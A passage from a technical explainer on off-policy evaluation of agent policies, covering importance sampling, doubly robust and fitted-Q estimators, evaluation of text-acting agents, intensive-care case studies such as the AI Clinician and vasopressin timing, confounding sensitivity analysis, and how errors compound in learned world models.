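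When the estimate of the old policy and the value model are both wrong, their errors multiply in the doubly robust estimate. Suppose the database agent has one decision left. The evaluator believes the old policy writes 25% of the time, but it actually writes 20% of the time. Her value model puts the risk of a write at 5%, but the true risk is 10%. The candidate's true value is 0.92. With unlimited logs, importance sampling would give 0.789, the value model 0.960 and the doubly robust estimator 0.928. The correction can also make the estimate worse. If she had believed the old policy wrote less than 10% of the time, her ratio for a write would have been more than double the true one, and the doubly robust estimate would have been further off than the value model's.

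The logs used in the final average also have to be independent of those used to fit Q̂. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the data at random, with half for the model and half for the estimate.

They also point out that the method removes only the variance that comes from the agent's choice of actions. If the environment is random, the long product of ratios still multiplies whatever the model couldn't predict. This matters a great deal in the database example. The standard errors below are calculated from the example's probabilities for 10,000 logs of ten decisions each. In the second, third and fifth rows, the point is deducted when the corruption happens.

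| Method | Standard error |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 2.16 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.88 |
| Doubly robust, with a perfect value model | 0.80 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.008 |
| State ratios, if known exactly | 0.012 |
| Running the candidate 10,000 times | 0.005 |

The doubly robust estimator is useless here even with a perfect value model. Fitted Q evaluation and state ratios do about a hundred times better because they can combine steps from different runs, which works only if the state contains everything that matters. Liu and colleagues note that in the worst case the error of any estimator must grow exponentially with the length of the run. An evaluator with long runs therefore has to assume something about the structure of the environment, and she needs good reason to believe that assumption.

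Thomas and Brunskill accept a little bias to get a more useful estimate. Their weighted doubly robust estimator self-normalises the weights. A second estimator, MAGIC, uses the weighted doubly robust estimator for the early part of each run, where each weight is a product of only a few probability ratios, and the model's predictions for the rest. It blends the estimates from several switching points to minimise the estimated squared error. In their simulations, MAGIC had the best general performance, and its squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods.

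### Which method wins

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) ran what is still the largest comparison of the classical methods, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, ranging from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro, and ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value. No method was consistently best. The table gives some of their recommendations, with the share of test conditions in which each method came within 10% of the best.

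| Conditions | Recommended method | Near the best |
|---|---|---:|
| Random environment, very different policies | Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% |
| Long runs, similar policies | State ratios | 19.0% |
| Short runs, similar policies | Per-decision, self-normalised importance sampling | 4.7% |
| A value model that fits the environment badly | MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |

Fitted Q evaluation did best when data was scarce. The combined methods were clearly better when the researchers hid part of the state, as one would expect, since the importance weights can correct a model that lacks some of the state. If the evaluator estimated the old policy's action probabilities badly, both importance sampling and the combined methods could do worse than a simple value model.

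The accuracy of state-ratio methods also depends on the setting. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested several estimators on two simulations of sepsis treatment with a fixed number of steps. The state-ratio methods, which were designed for other kinds of task, had errors that came mostly from bias. The paper's method pools histories that reach the same state and averages their weights, without fitting a model of how the patient changes. It cut the typical error from 0.291 to 0.057 in one simulation and from 0.053 to 0.027 in the other.

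Newer methods generate artificial runs of the target policy. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model on short pieces of the logged runs. Such a model turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. During generation, the method steers the model towards actions that the target policy prefers and, more weakly, away from those that the behaviour policy prefers. Each new piece starts from the state where the last one ended. If no action ratio exceeds κ, the paper's bound on the error grows with κ^w, where w is the length of a piece, rather than κ^T, where T is the length of the whole run. Pieces of eight steps worked best in tasks of up to 768 steps.

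On five simulated control tasks and three measures of accuracy, STITCH-OPE beat six other methods in 11 of 15 comparisons. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a state-ratio method and an earlier diffusion method both estimated the policy values more accurately. STITCH-OPE can also evaluate robot policies that are themselves diffusion models. Importance sampling and doubly robust estimation can't easily do this because such policies don't provide explicit action probabilities.

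Goli and colleagues also varied the length of the runs on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Of the six methods tested, importance sampling was the second most accurate at 128 steps and the second least accurate at 1,000. Fitted Q evaluation was the least accurate at every length, although it did well in Voloshin's study. The two studies' tasks, data and implementations differ too much to explain the discrepancy. Testing a method on something close to the evaluator's own problem is better than relying on a general ranking, and the branched runs in the last section are one way to do that. STITCH-OPE is unproven outside robotics, and Goli and colleagues warn that it may generate impossible runs if the target policy often takes actions that the behaviour policy never took.

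### Confidence intervals

An estimate of 0.9 with no indication of its uncertainty isn't much use for a safety decision. A strict interval is possible in principle. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent values within a range of width M. With probability at least 1 − δ, that average lies within

M · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of its true mean. For the database candidate, M is the largest possible weight, about a million. A 95% interval of ±0.1 would then need about 200 trillion logs. Tighter inequalities exist, but Thomas and Brunskill say that strict bounds often require an impractical amount of data, and that researchers use approximate ones.

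The usual approximate confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, calculated from the logs. It can fail when the estimate is badly wrong, which is when the evaluator most needs it. In the two-thirds of cases where 1,000 database logs contain no successful run with more than six writes, the estimate is around 0.07 and the interval ends far below the true value of 0.434. The missing runs would have raised both the estimate and its apparent variance, so without them the estimate is too low and looks more precise than it is.

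Methods that avoid long products of weights can also be overconfident. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) simulated sets of 1,000 to 5,000 logged runs of two to ten steps and calculated nominal 95% intervals for several estimators. The intervals for a direct estimator contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, and this got worse as the runs got longer.

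*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) builds prediction intervals without assuming a particular distribution of rewards. To evaluate a new policy, the method still has to estimate importance weights over short segments of each run, and errors in these weights weaken its guarantee. Longer segments make the weights harder to estimate, especially if the new policy is very different from the one that produced the logged runs.

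### Agents that act in text

The database agent chooses between two actions, but a language model might choose among all possible shell commands or email replies. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an action has 200 tokens and the new model gives each of them a probability 5% lower than the old model did. The ratio for that action is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. After twenty such actions, the weight is around 10^−89. Real ratios are also extreme. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports measured factors of up to e^35, more than 10^15, over whole runs of a text-based household task.

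Much of this variation is unrelated to what the agent achieves. "ls -la" and "ls -al" list the same files, but a model may be much more likely to write one than the other, and they count as different actions when the weight is computed. Gonuguntla argues that free text also violates the coverage condition, because the old model gives almost no probability to most of what the new model would write. If the old model ran at temperature zero, the logs contain only one action per history, so coverage fails wherever the new model would do something else, and no weighting can recover the missing outcome.

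Often the evaluator can't calculate the ratios. Companies that sell access to a model may not reveal its token probabilities, and the model that produced an old log may no longer exist. She can train another model to imitate the logged behaviour and use its probabilities, but *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that estimating the behaviour policy this way introduces bias. When an action is hundreds of tokens long, a small error per token becomes a large error in the weight.

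Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need these probabilities. The evaluator can run the new model on each logged history to get its next action, which takes some compute but doesn't affect the real environment. The value model then estimates the value of that action. Since no two long histories are the same, the estimate will nearly always be for a combination of history and action that was not in the value model's training data, and the evaluator has no easy way to tell whether it is accurate.

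One workaround is to weight choices coarser than the exact wording of each reply. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses only the coach's choice of tool and style. The paper estimates the old policy's probabilities for these choices with classifiers, multiplies the two ratios, caps them at 50 and self-normalises. The result is biased if wording affects users in ways that tool and style don't capture. The evaluation also treats each turn separately, and the paper doesn't claim an unbiased value for long conversations.

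Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, drop the ratios and compare the meanings of texts. They assume that people have rated a limited number of the old model's responses, that the new model has produced many unrated ones, and that an automatic judge can score both. The estimate is

Ĵ = average judge score of the new responses + Σ_i w_i · (human rating_i − judge score_i),

where the sum runs over the old responses. This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with the judge as the value model. The weights come from optimal transport, a method for finding the least costly way to turn one distribution into another. Each response becomes a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and an old response gets more weight if it lies near many of the new ones.

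Xiang and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated samples. When the two distributions barely overlapped, nearly all the ordinary ratios were close to zero, so the doubly robust correction almost vanished. OTROPE had the lowest average error and also outperformed the other estimators on real language-model tasks. But these tasks all involve single responses, which the new model can produce without any environment. Evaluating an agent on a website would also require the site's responses to the agent's new actions, which the logs don't contain.

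## Hidden causes and untried actions: evidence from intensive care

Off-policy evaluation assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the logged actions and their outcomes, and that the logs include the actions the new policy would take. If either assumption fails, collecting more logs of the same kind won't help. Intensive care is a good place to study these failures because hospitals keep detailed records and randomised trials sometimes provide an independent check.

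### When sicker patients get more treatment

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug raises survival by ten percentage points in both groups.

| Patients | Survivors, treated | Survivors, untreated |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 severe | 240 of 400 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| 500 mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
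| All 1,000 | 330 of 500 (66%) | 370 of 500 (74%) |

Overall, the treated patients do worse, because most of them were severely ill to begin with.

If the log records severity, the evaluator can correct for this by averaging the two groups' survival rates equally. Treating everyone would give 75% survival and treating nobody would give 65%. Importance weighting gives the same answer. To evaluate treating everyone, she gives each treated severe patient a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each treated mild patient a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the estimate is (240 × 1.25 + 90 × 5)/1,000 = 0.75. If the log omits severity, she sees only that doctors treated half the patients, so she gives every treated patient a weight of 2. Her estimate is then 0.66, and more patients would make it more precise without correcting the error.

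A world model trained without data on severity learns the same error. Its best possible predictions are 66% survival with the drug and 74% without. In its rollouts, a policy of never treating would raise survival from the doctors' 70% to 74%, but in reality survival would fall to 65%. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't reveal the problem, because its predictions are correct when these doctors decide who gets the drug and go wrong only when a new policy changes that.

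Real models also use blood pressure and laboratory results, which partly show how sick a patient is, so the error is often smaller than in this example. Other causes may leave little trace in the data. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) identifies palliative care as one. When doctors stop trying to cure a dying patient, they reduce treatment and the patient dies. If the log omits their decision, a policy may learn to reduce treatment for similar patients who could have recovered. The paper found that mean squared error, a standard measure of fit, did not detect this problem.

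Michael Oberst and David Sontag tested a policy in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that weighted importance sampling and a model learned from the logs both overestimated the policy's performance, which was poor in the simulator.

### Treatments nobody tried

Now suppose the log does record severity, but the doctors treated every severe patient. The log then contains no information about how severe patients fare without the drug, so their survival rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Mild patients survive 80% of the time without it, so the value of never treating lies between 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Logging more patients treated in the same way wouldn't narrow that range.

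A learning algorithm fills such gaps by extrapolating, often overestimating how well rarely tried actions would work. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found that policies trained on intensive care records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died. Minimal treatment had few recorded deaths in this group because doctors had hardly ever tried it.

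### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy learned from such records is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), using 17,083 admissions to one American teaching hospital. They used 48 variables to group patients into a limited number of states. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The reward was +100 points if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

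The researchers then evaluated the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave it a median value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to be close to its recommendations.

A rough calculation suggests that 84.5 is implausibly high. In the test data, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, a death rate that would give a score of about 67 without discounting for delay. If the doctors' score of 56.9 reflects that death rate, discounting reduced scores by about 15%. With the same discounting, a score of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died.

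Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had described the weaknesses of this kind of evaluation a few months earlier. They trained a similar policy on data from 19,275 patients in the same database, so their figures apply to the general approach rather than to the AI Clinician.

Their policy always recommended a single action in each state, so a patient whose doctors departed from it even once had a weight of zero. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight. These patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

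With so few matches, the unweighted estimates spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible −100 to 100. Self-normalised estimates were more realistic but still too noisy to show whether the learned policy did better than the doctors. One estimator favoured never treating anyone, because it counted only patients who had received neither fluid nor vasopressors, and these patients were less ill.

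A model-based estimate was far less noisy, but it put the learned policy's value at about 70. The reward shrank by 5% with each interval, so the doctors' policy, with 21% mortality, had a value of 0.95^13 × (79 − 21), or about 30. Preventing every death would raise that to only about 51, so to reach 70, patients would also have had to leave intensive care in roughly half the time.

The recommendations were unstable. When the researchers regrouped patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. The choice of time step can also affect the policy. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that forcing irregular decisions into fixed intervals can produce policies that adapt badly to the actual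 timing of decisions. Retrospective evaluation doesn't detect this problem if it uses data divided into the same intervals.

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues graphed mortality the same way for their own policy and found it lowest where doctors had agreed with the policy. They got similar graphs for random doses and for no treatment. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, who are most likely to die, so a policy that recommends low doses looks good whether or not those doses help.

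Doctors can also have information that the model lacks. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that doctors are usually modelled as choosing at random among the treatments common in each state. If they choose using information missing from the data, they may get better results than the learned policy even when the estimated value of their choices is lower.

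Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies close to existing practice, checking the effective sample size and asking clinicians whether the chosen states make sense.

### The OVISS study

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision in the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Patients in septic shock, when blood pressure falls dangerously low, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add another vasopressor, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. The study used reinforcement learning to find a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin.

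The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals in three external datasets. In the external data, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

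The rule scored an estimated 31 reward points more than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The reward combined mortality with four measures of the patient's condition, so the difference doesn't measure lives saved. A second analysis compared hours when doctors acted as the rule recommended with hours when they didn't, after reweighting for recorded differences. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this odds ratio would correspond to a mortality of about 35%.

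The result was consistent across the three external datasets. That is good evidence that the rule hadn't merely fitted peculiarities of the California hospitals, but it doesn't rule out confounding. If doctors everywhere delay vasopressin for the same unrecorded reasons, the same bias will appear in every dataset.

Coverage was better than in Gottesman's study because doctors start vasopressin at many different points. But of the 8,884 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, only 2,362 received it, and only 338 started it in the recommended hour. The mortality result also depended on modelling choices. Discounting later rewards more heavily moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1. The association was no longer statistically significant with two-hour time steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

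The researchers also tested whether agreement with the rule predicted whether patients died in odd or even time blocks, which it shouldn't affect. They found no link, but this test couldn't have detected hidden severity, which would increase deaths in both.

Other evidence gave reasons for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), and describes the OVISS benefit as larger than expected. Those trials mostly don't settle when to start vasopressin. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses a 2025 analysis of large public databases and concludes that the severity of shock matters more than any particular time cutoff.

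### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result. In the example of the 1,000 patients, when severity is missing from the log, the drug appears to reduce survival from 74% to 66%. The log could show the same rates even if the drug did nothing. If 300 patients would die whatever the doctors did, and the doctors treated 170 of them and 330 of the other 700, the log would show 170 deaths among 500 treated patients and 130 among 500 untreated ones, which are survival rates of 66% and 74%.

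The odds of treatment for the patients who will die are 170 to 130, or 1.31, while the odds for all patients are 1. A hidden cause that changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.31 could therefore explain the entire apparent harm. If the hidden cause were stronger, the drug might be beneficial, as in the original example.

To turn this into bounds, the evaluator can assume that hidden causes change any patient's odds of treatment by at most a chosen factor, usually written Γ. In the example, a treated patient's weight is then between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ, and the average weight must still be 2. She finds the lowest possible value of treating everyone by giving the largest permitted weights to patients who died, and the highest by giving them to survivors. She does the same with untreated patients to evaluate treating nobody.

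| Γ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody gets the drug |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 66% | 74% |
| 1.31 | 61–70% | 70–77% |
| 2 | 50–75% | 61–81% |
| 4 | 41–79% | 46–84% |

Severity in the example corresponds to Γ = 4, because the odds of treatment are 4 for severe patients and 1/4 for mild ones. The bounds at that level contain the true values, 75% and 65%, but are too wide to show which policy is better.

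The bounds can widen quickly over repeated decisions. If doctors seldom take an action, its weight can be wrong by a factor of nearly Γ, so with Γ = 1.31 the product over ten such decisions could be wrong by a factor of almost 15. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) gets more useful bounds by assuming that the hidden cause directly affects only one decision in the sequence. This assumption might suit a case where an unrecorded fact influences the first treatment and doctors base later treatments on recorded results.

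Medical studies more often report an E-value. This is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

OVISS reported an E-value of 1.46, which follows from its odds ratio of 0.81. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, which here is 0.9. The E-value formula requires a ratio of at least 1, so 0.9 is inverted to 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or 1.46. The same calculation for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, gives only 1.27.

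So a hidden factor that made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely, and cut the risk of death by the same factor, could account for the whole OVISS result. Such a factor would be much weaker than severity in the worked example, where severe patients are four times as likely as mild ones to receive treatment and at least 2.5 times as likely to die. The OVISS models didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors removed or drained it, and either might have a strong enough effect to explain the result.

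A large E-value can also mislead. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for preventing further strokes on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21%, so Rhee used fitted Q evaluation. With one version of the reward, the learned policy scored 0.0101 points higher than the doctors (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37. Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcomes the part that was predictable before treatment. Both policies start with the same patients, so this should have shifted both values by the same amount. Instead, the difference between them fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant.

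The regression probably did not adjust fully for how ill the patients were, even though the registry recorded it. An E-value does not measure errors of that kind. Rhee's approximate version also divides the effect by its standard error, so a precise estimate of a tiny effect can produce a large E-value.

### A trial of earlier vasopressin

A randomised trial would rule out hidden causes. In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reported that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor recovery in a study of 3,959 patients with septic shock at 13 American hospitals. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) attributes the study to researchers at Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City.

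The study appears to be VASSPR, a trial that randomised whole hospitals and switched them between two strategies. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes these as starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, or waiting until they reach 0.4. The difference between these two doses is larger than the one between the OVISS rule and the doctors.

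If about 40% of patients died, a comparison of this size would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or somewhat more after accounting for the grouping of patients by hospital. A five-point reduction in mortality like the one OVISS suggested would probably have been visible. But doctors could depart from the assigned threshold when they thought it best, which would have made the two groups more alike.

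The trial is therefore substantial evidence against a large average benefit from starting vasopressin earlier. It didn't test the OVISS rule, which also uses lactate, organ failure and time since the onset of shock, and might still identify patients who benefit. Finding out would require a trial that randomises patients between the rule's recommendations and usual care. Kalimouttou and colleagues say such a trial is necessary before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

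## How a learned world model evaluates a policy, and how its errors grow

When a new policy cannot be tried in the real environment, an evaluator can run it inside a world model fitted to the logs. Any confounding or gaps in the logs carry over to the model. The model also adds its own errors, which can grow over a run because each prediction becomes the input for the next.

### The rollout procedure

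To build the model, the evaluator splits the logs into single steps and trains a network to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. She may also train one model to predict when a run ends and another to score finished runs.

To evaluate a policy, she starts from a real state. The policy picks an action, the model generates the next state, and the policy picks its next action from that, until the run ends. The scorer gives the run a score R̂. She repeats this N times and averages:

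Ĵ = (1/N) Σ_i R̂_i.

This is a closed-loop rollout, because the policy reacts to the simulated observations. In an open-loop rollout, she would feed the model a fixed list of recorded actions. That lets her compare the model's predictions with what really happened, but it doesn't test a new policy.

*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure with robots. The policy chooses a short series of movements, a video model generates the frames that would follow, and the policy receives the last frame before choosing again. A separate scorer rates short stretches of the finished video, averages the highest ratings and counts the run as a success if the average passes a threshold.

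Errors can enter at every stage. The starting states may be easier than those the policy will meet in deployment. The policy may act differently because a simulated observation looks slightly wrong, and the model may generate the wrong next state. The scorer may score the result incorrectly. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that even a scorer that is accurate on real states can become less reliable late in a rollout, because it is scoring simulated states that have drifted from the real ones. Averaging over more rollouts doesn't correct any of these errors.

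### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how far small errors in a model can shift its estimate of a policy's value. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the original version in 2002. Lobel and Parr found the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

Suppose a run has T steps and ends with a single reward between 0 and 1. For a given policy, P(s′|s) is the real probability of moving from state s to state s′, and P̂(s′|s) is the model's. The total variation distance between them is

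½ Σ_s′ |P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)|,

which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If this is at most e in every state, and the scorer is correct, then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ T · e.

Lobel and Parr's proof follows the overlap between the real and simulated distributions over states, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap is 1 at the start, because both runs begin in the same state. At each step, at least a share 1 − e of the overlapping probability moves to the same states in both. After T steps, the overlap is therefore at least (1 − e)^T. Only the rest can change the average score, and it can change it by at most 1, so

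|J − Ĵ| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ T · e.

If the scorer can be wrong by up to r, the limit rises by r. If every step has a reward between 0 and 1, an early mistake can affect all later rewards, and the limit becomes e · T(T − 1)/2. For ten steps, that is 45e instead of 10e.

In the database example, suppose the old policy wrote mostly when traffic was light, so the model learned a corruption risk of 0.05 per write instead of the true 0.1. The candidate writes 80% of the time, so the model predicts that the data survive a step with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.96. Over ten steps, it predicts a success rate of 0.96^10 = 0.665, but the true rate is 0.434. The per-step error e is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the simple limit is 0.4 and the tighter one is 0.335, compared with an actual error of 0.23.

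A model that never predicted corruption would have an error exactly equal to the tighter limit. It would value the candidate at 1.00, which is 0.566 too high, and the limit is 1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.566.

The simple limit guarantees an estimate within 0.05 over fifty steps only if e is at most 0.001. The evaluator usually can't check this, because she would need to know the model's error in every state the new policy might reach.

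### Why unfamiliar policies suffer most

The same model is much more accurate for the old policy, which relies less on the action that the model gets wrong.

| Policy | True value | Model's estimate | Error | Limit T · e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old, writes 20% of the time | 0.817 | 0.904 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Candidate, writes 80% of the time | 0.434 | 0.665 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the error in a policy's estimated value as a sum of the model's one-step errors along the path that policy would take. Testing the model on held-out logs measures these errors only along the path of the policy that generated the logs.

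*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) separates what the logs can test from what they can't. If b is the old policy and π the new one, then

|J_π − Ĵ_π| ≤ |J_π − J_b| + |J_b − Ĵ_b| + |Ĵ_b − Ĵ_π|.

The middle term is the model's error for the old policy, here 0.09, which the evaluator can estimate by comparing simulated runs with logged ones. The outer terms measure how much the two policies differ, in reality and in the model. Here they are 0.38 and 0.24, so the three terms add up to a limit of 0.71. That is about three times the actual error, but the evaluator can't rule out an error that large by testing the model on the old policy's logs.

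### How rollouts go wrong

A small error can grow over many steps, which is known as compounding. Suppose each prediction adds an error of size ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by L. After H steps, the total is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

With L = 1.1, this comes to about 138,000ε after 100 steps, but with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10ε. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that errors grow quickly unless the dynamics are contractive, meaning that they shrink differences between states.

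In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found both patterns in models of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Models trained to predict only one or two steps ahead amplified small errors in their own state, while models trained on eight or more steps of their own predictions damped such errors. A model that damps errors can still settle on the wrong state.

Poor coverage can make even the first prediction wrong. Suppose the database also allows bulk writes, which corrupt the data 20% of the time, and the old policy tried only five. There is a 33% chance that all five succeeded. If they did, a model that copied the observed frequencies would predict that bulk writes never corrupt the data. It would give a policy of ten bulk writes a value of 1.00, when the true value is 0.107.

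A model can also learn to ignore actions. In the old policy's logs, 2% of steps with clean data end in corruption. A model that predicted a 2% risk at every step, whatever the agent did, would match this overall rate. It would give the old policy exactly the right value, 0.817, but it would also give that value to every other policy.

Some models lose information that matters later. The model in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which simulated part of the shooting game Doom, couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room. The video model in *GroundedDream* generates each new stretch from the last frame of the previous one, so if the robot's arm hides an object in that frame, the object may be missing from the next stretch.

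A learned model may predict states correctly and still be wrong about rewards or when a run ends. Singh's ANYmal recording contained 10,000 steps of walking and no falls, so models trained on it had no examples of a run ending in a fall. For policies trained inside three of these models, the models predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of runs. Singh then tested the same policies in a separate, hand-built physics simulation, which stood in for the real world, and the robot fell in every run.

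### Accurate steps, realistic images and correct rankings

A model can predict most single steps correctly and still miss the rare events that decide whether a run succeeds. For example, a model that always predicts clean data would be right at 98% of the steps where the old policy had clean data, but it would give every policy a perfect score.

It can also favour the wrong model. Singh compared training the ANYmal model on the true previous state at every step with training it to continue from its own predictions. Singh also removed 30% of the weights from trained models to make them smaller. In the table, skill is a model's advantage over predicting that nothing changes, and 100 steps are two seconds of movement.

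| Steps ahead | Error when trained on true states, relative to training on its own predictions | Skill left after removing 30% of weights |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 24 | 1.5 | 83% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 39% |
| 368 | 5.0 | −41% |

An evaluator who checked only one step ahead would choose the worse training method and conclude that the smaller model was nearly as good as the original.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a similar problem with a planner that used a world model to choose actions in a simple navigation task. Three versions of the model differed sevenfold in one-step error. The more accurate versions did better when the goal was near. When the goal was distant, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the other two finished farther from the goal than random actions did. Each version came from a single training run, so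 this reversal may not be typical, but it shows that one-step accuracy doesn't guarantee good plans.

A world model can also produce more realistic images without getting better at telling successful actions from failed ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests of robot video models, a model trained with a method called Self Forcing produced much more realistic frames than the basic model, scoring 10.5 instead of 20.2 on a standard measure of visual difference. But it had a 70% chance of ranking a successful action sequence above a failed one, compared with 71% for the basic model and 50% for random guessing.

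A biased model can still rank policies correctly if it is biased in the same direction for all of them. In the database example, the model gives the old policy a value of 0.904 and the candidate 0.665, so the safer policy ranks higher. If the model assigns each write a risk of q, a policy that writes with probability p at every step has a simulated value of (1 − qp)^T. For any q above zero, this value falls as p rises, so even a model with q = 0.01 would rank all such policies correctly.

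A correct ranking is enough to choose between two policies, but it doesn't show that either is safe. If the company required a success rate of at least 60%, the candidate would pass in the model and fail in reality, unless the evaluator corrected the estimate with real trials. The ranking can itself be wrong when the model's errors vary between policies, as with the bulk-write policy, which would come first in the model and last in reality.

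### Tracing a gap to particular errors

When a policy does well in the model but badly in reality, the model may have made thousands of small errors, most of them harmless. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces counterfactual debugging, a method for finding the errors that caused the difference in score.

It starts from the disappointing real run and builds hybrid versions that use the real dynamics at some steps and the model's at the others. For example, if switching step 40 to the model's dynamics restores the high score, the difference between the model and reality at that step was responsible for the low score.

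Testing one step at a time can miss causes that act together. Suppose a run failed because writes at steps 3 and 7 both collided with another process, which the model didn't predict. Switching either step alone wouldn't save the run, but switching both would. The method therefore uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The value for step t is

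φ_t = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (n − |Z| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ],

where n is the number of steps, Z runs over all sets of the other steps, and f(Z) is the change in score from switching the steps in Z. In the example, steps 3 and 7 each receive half the blame.

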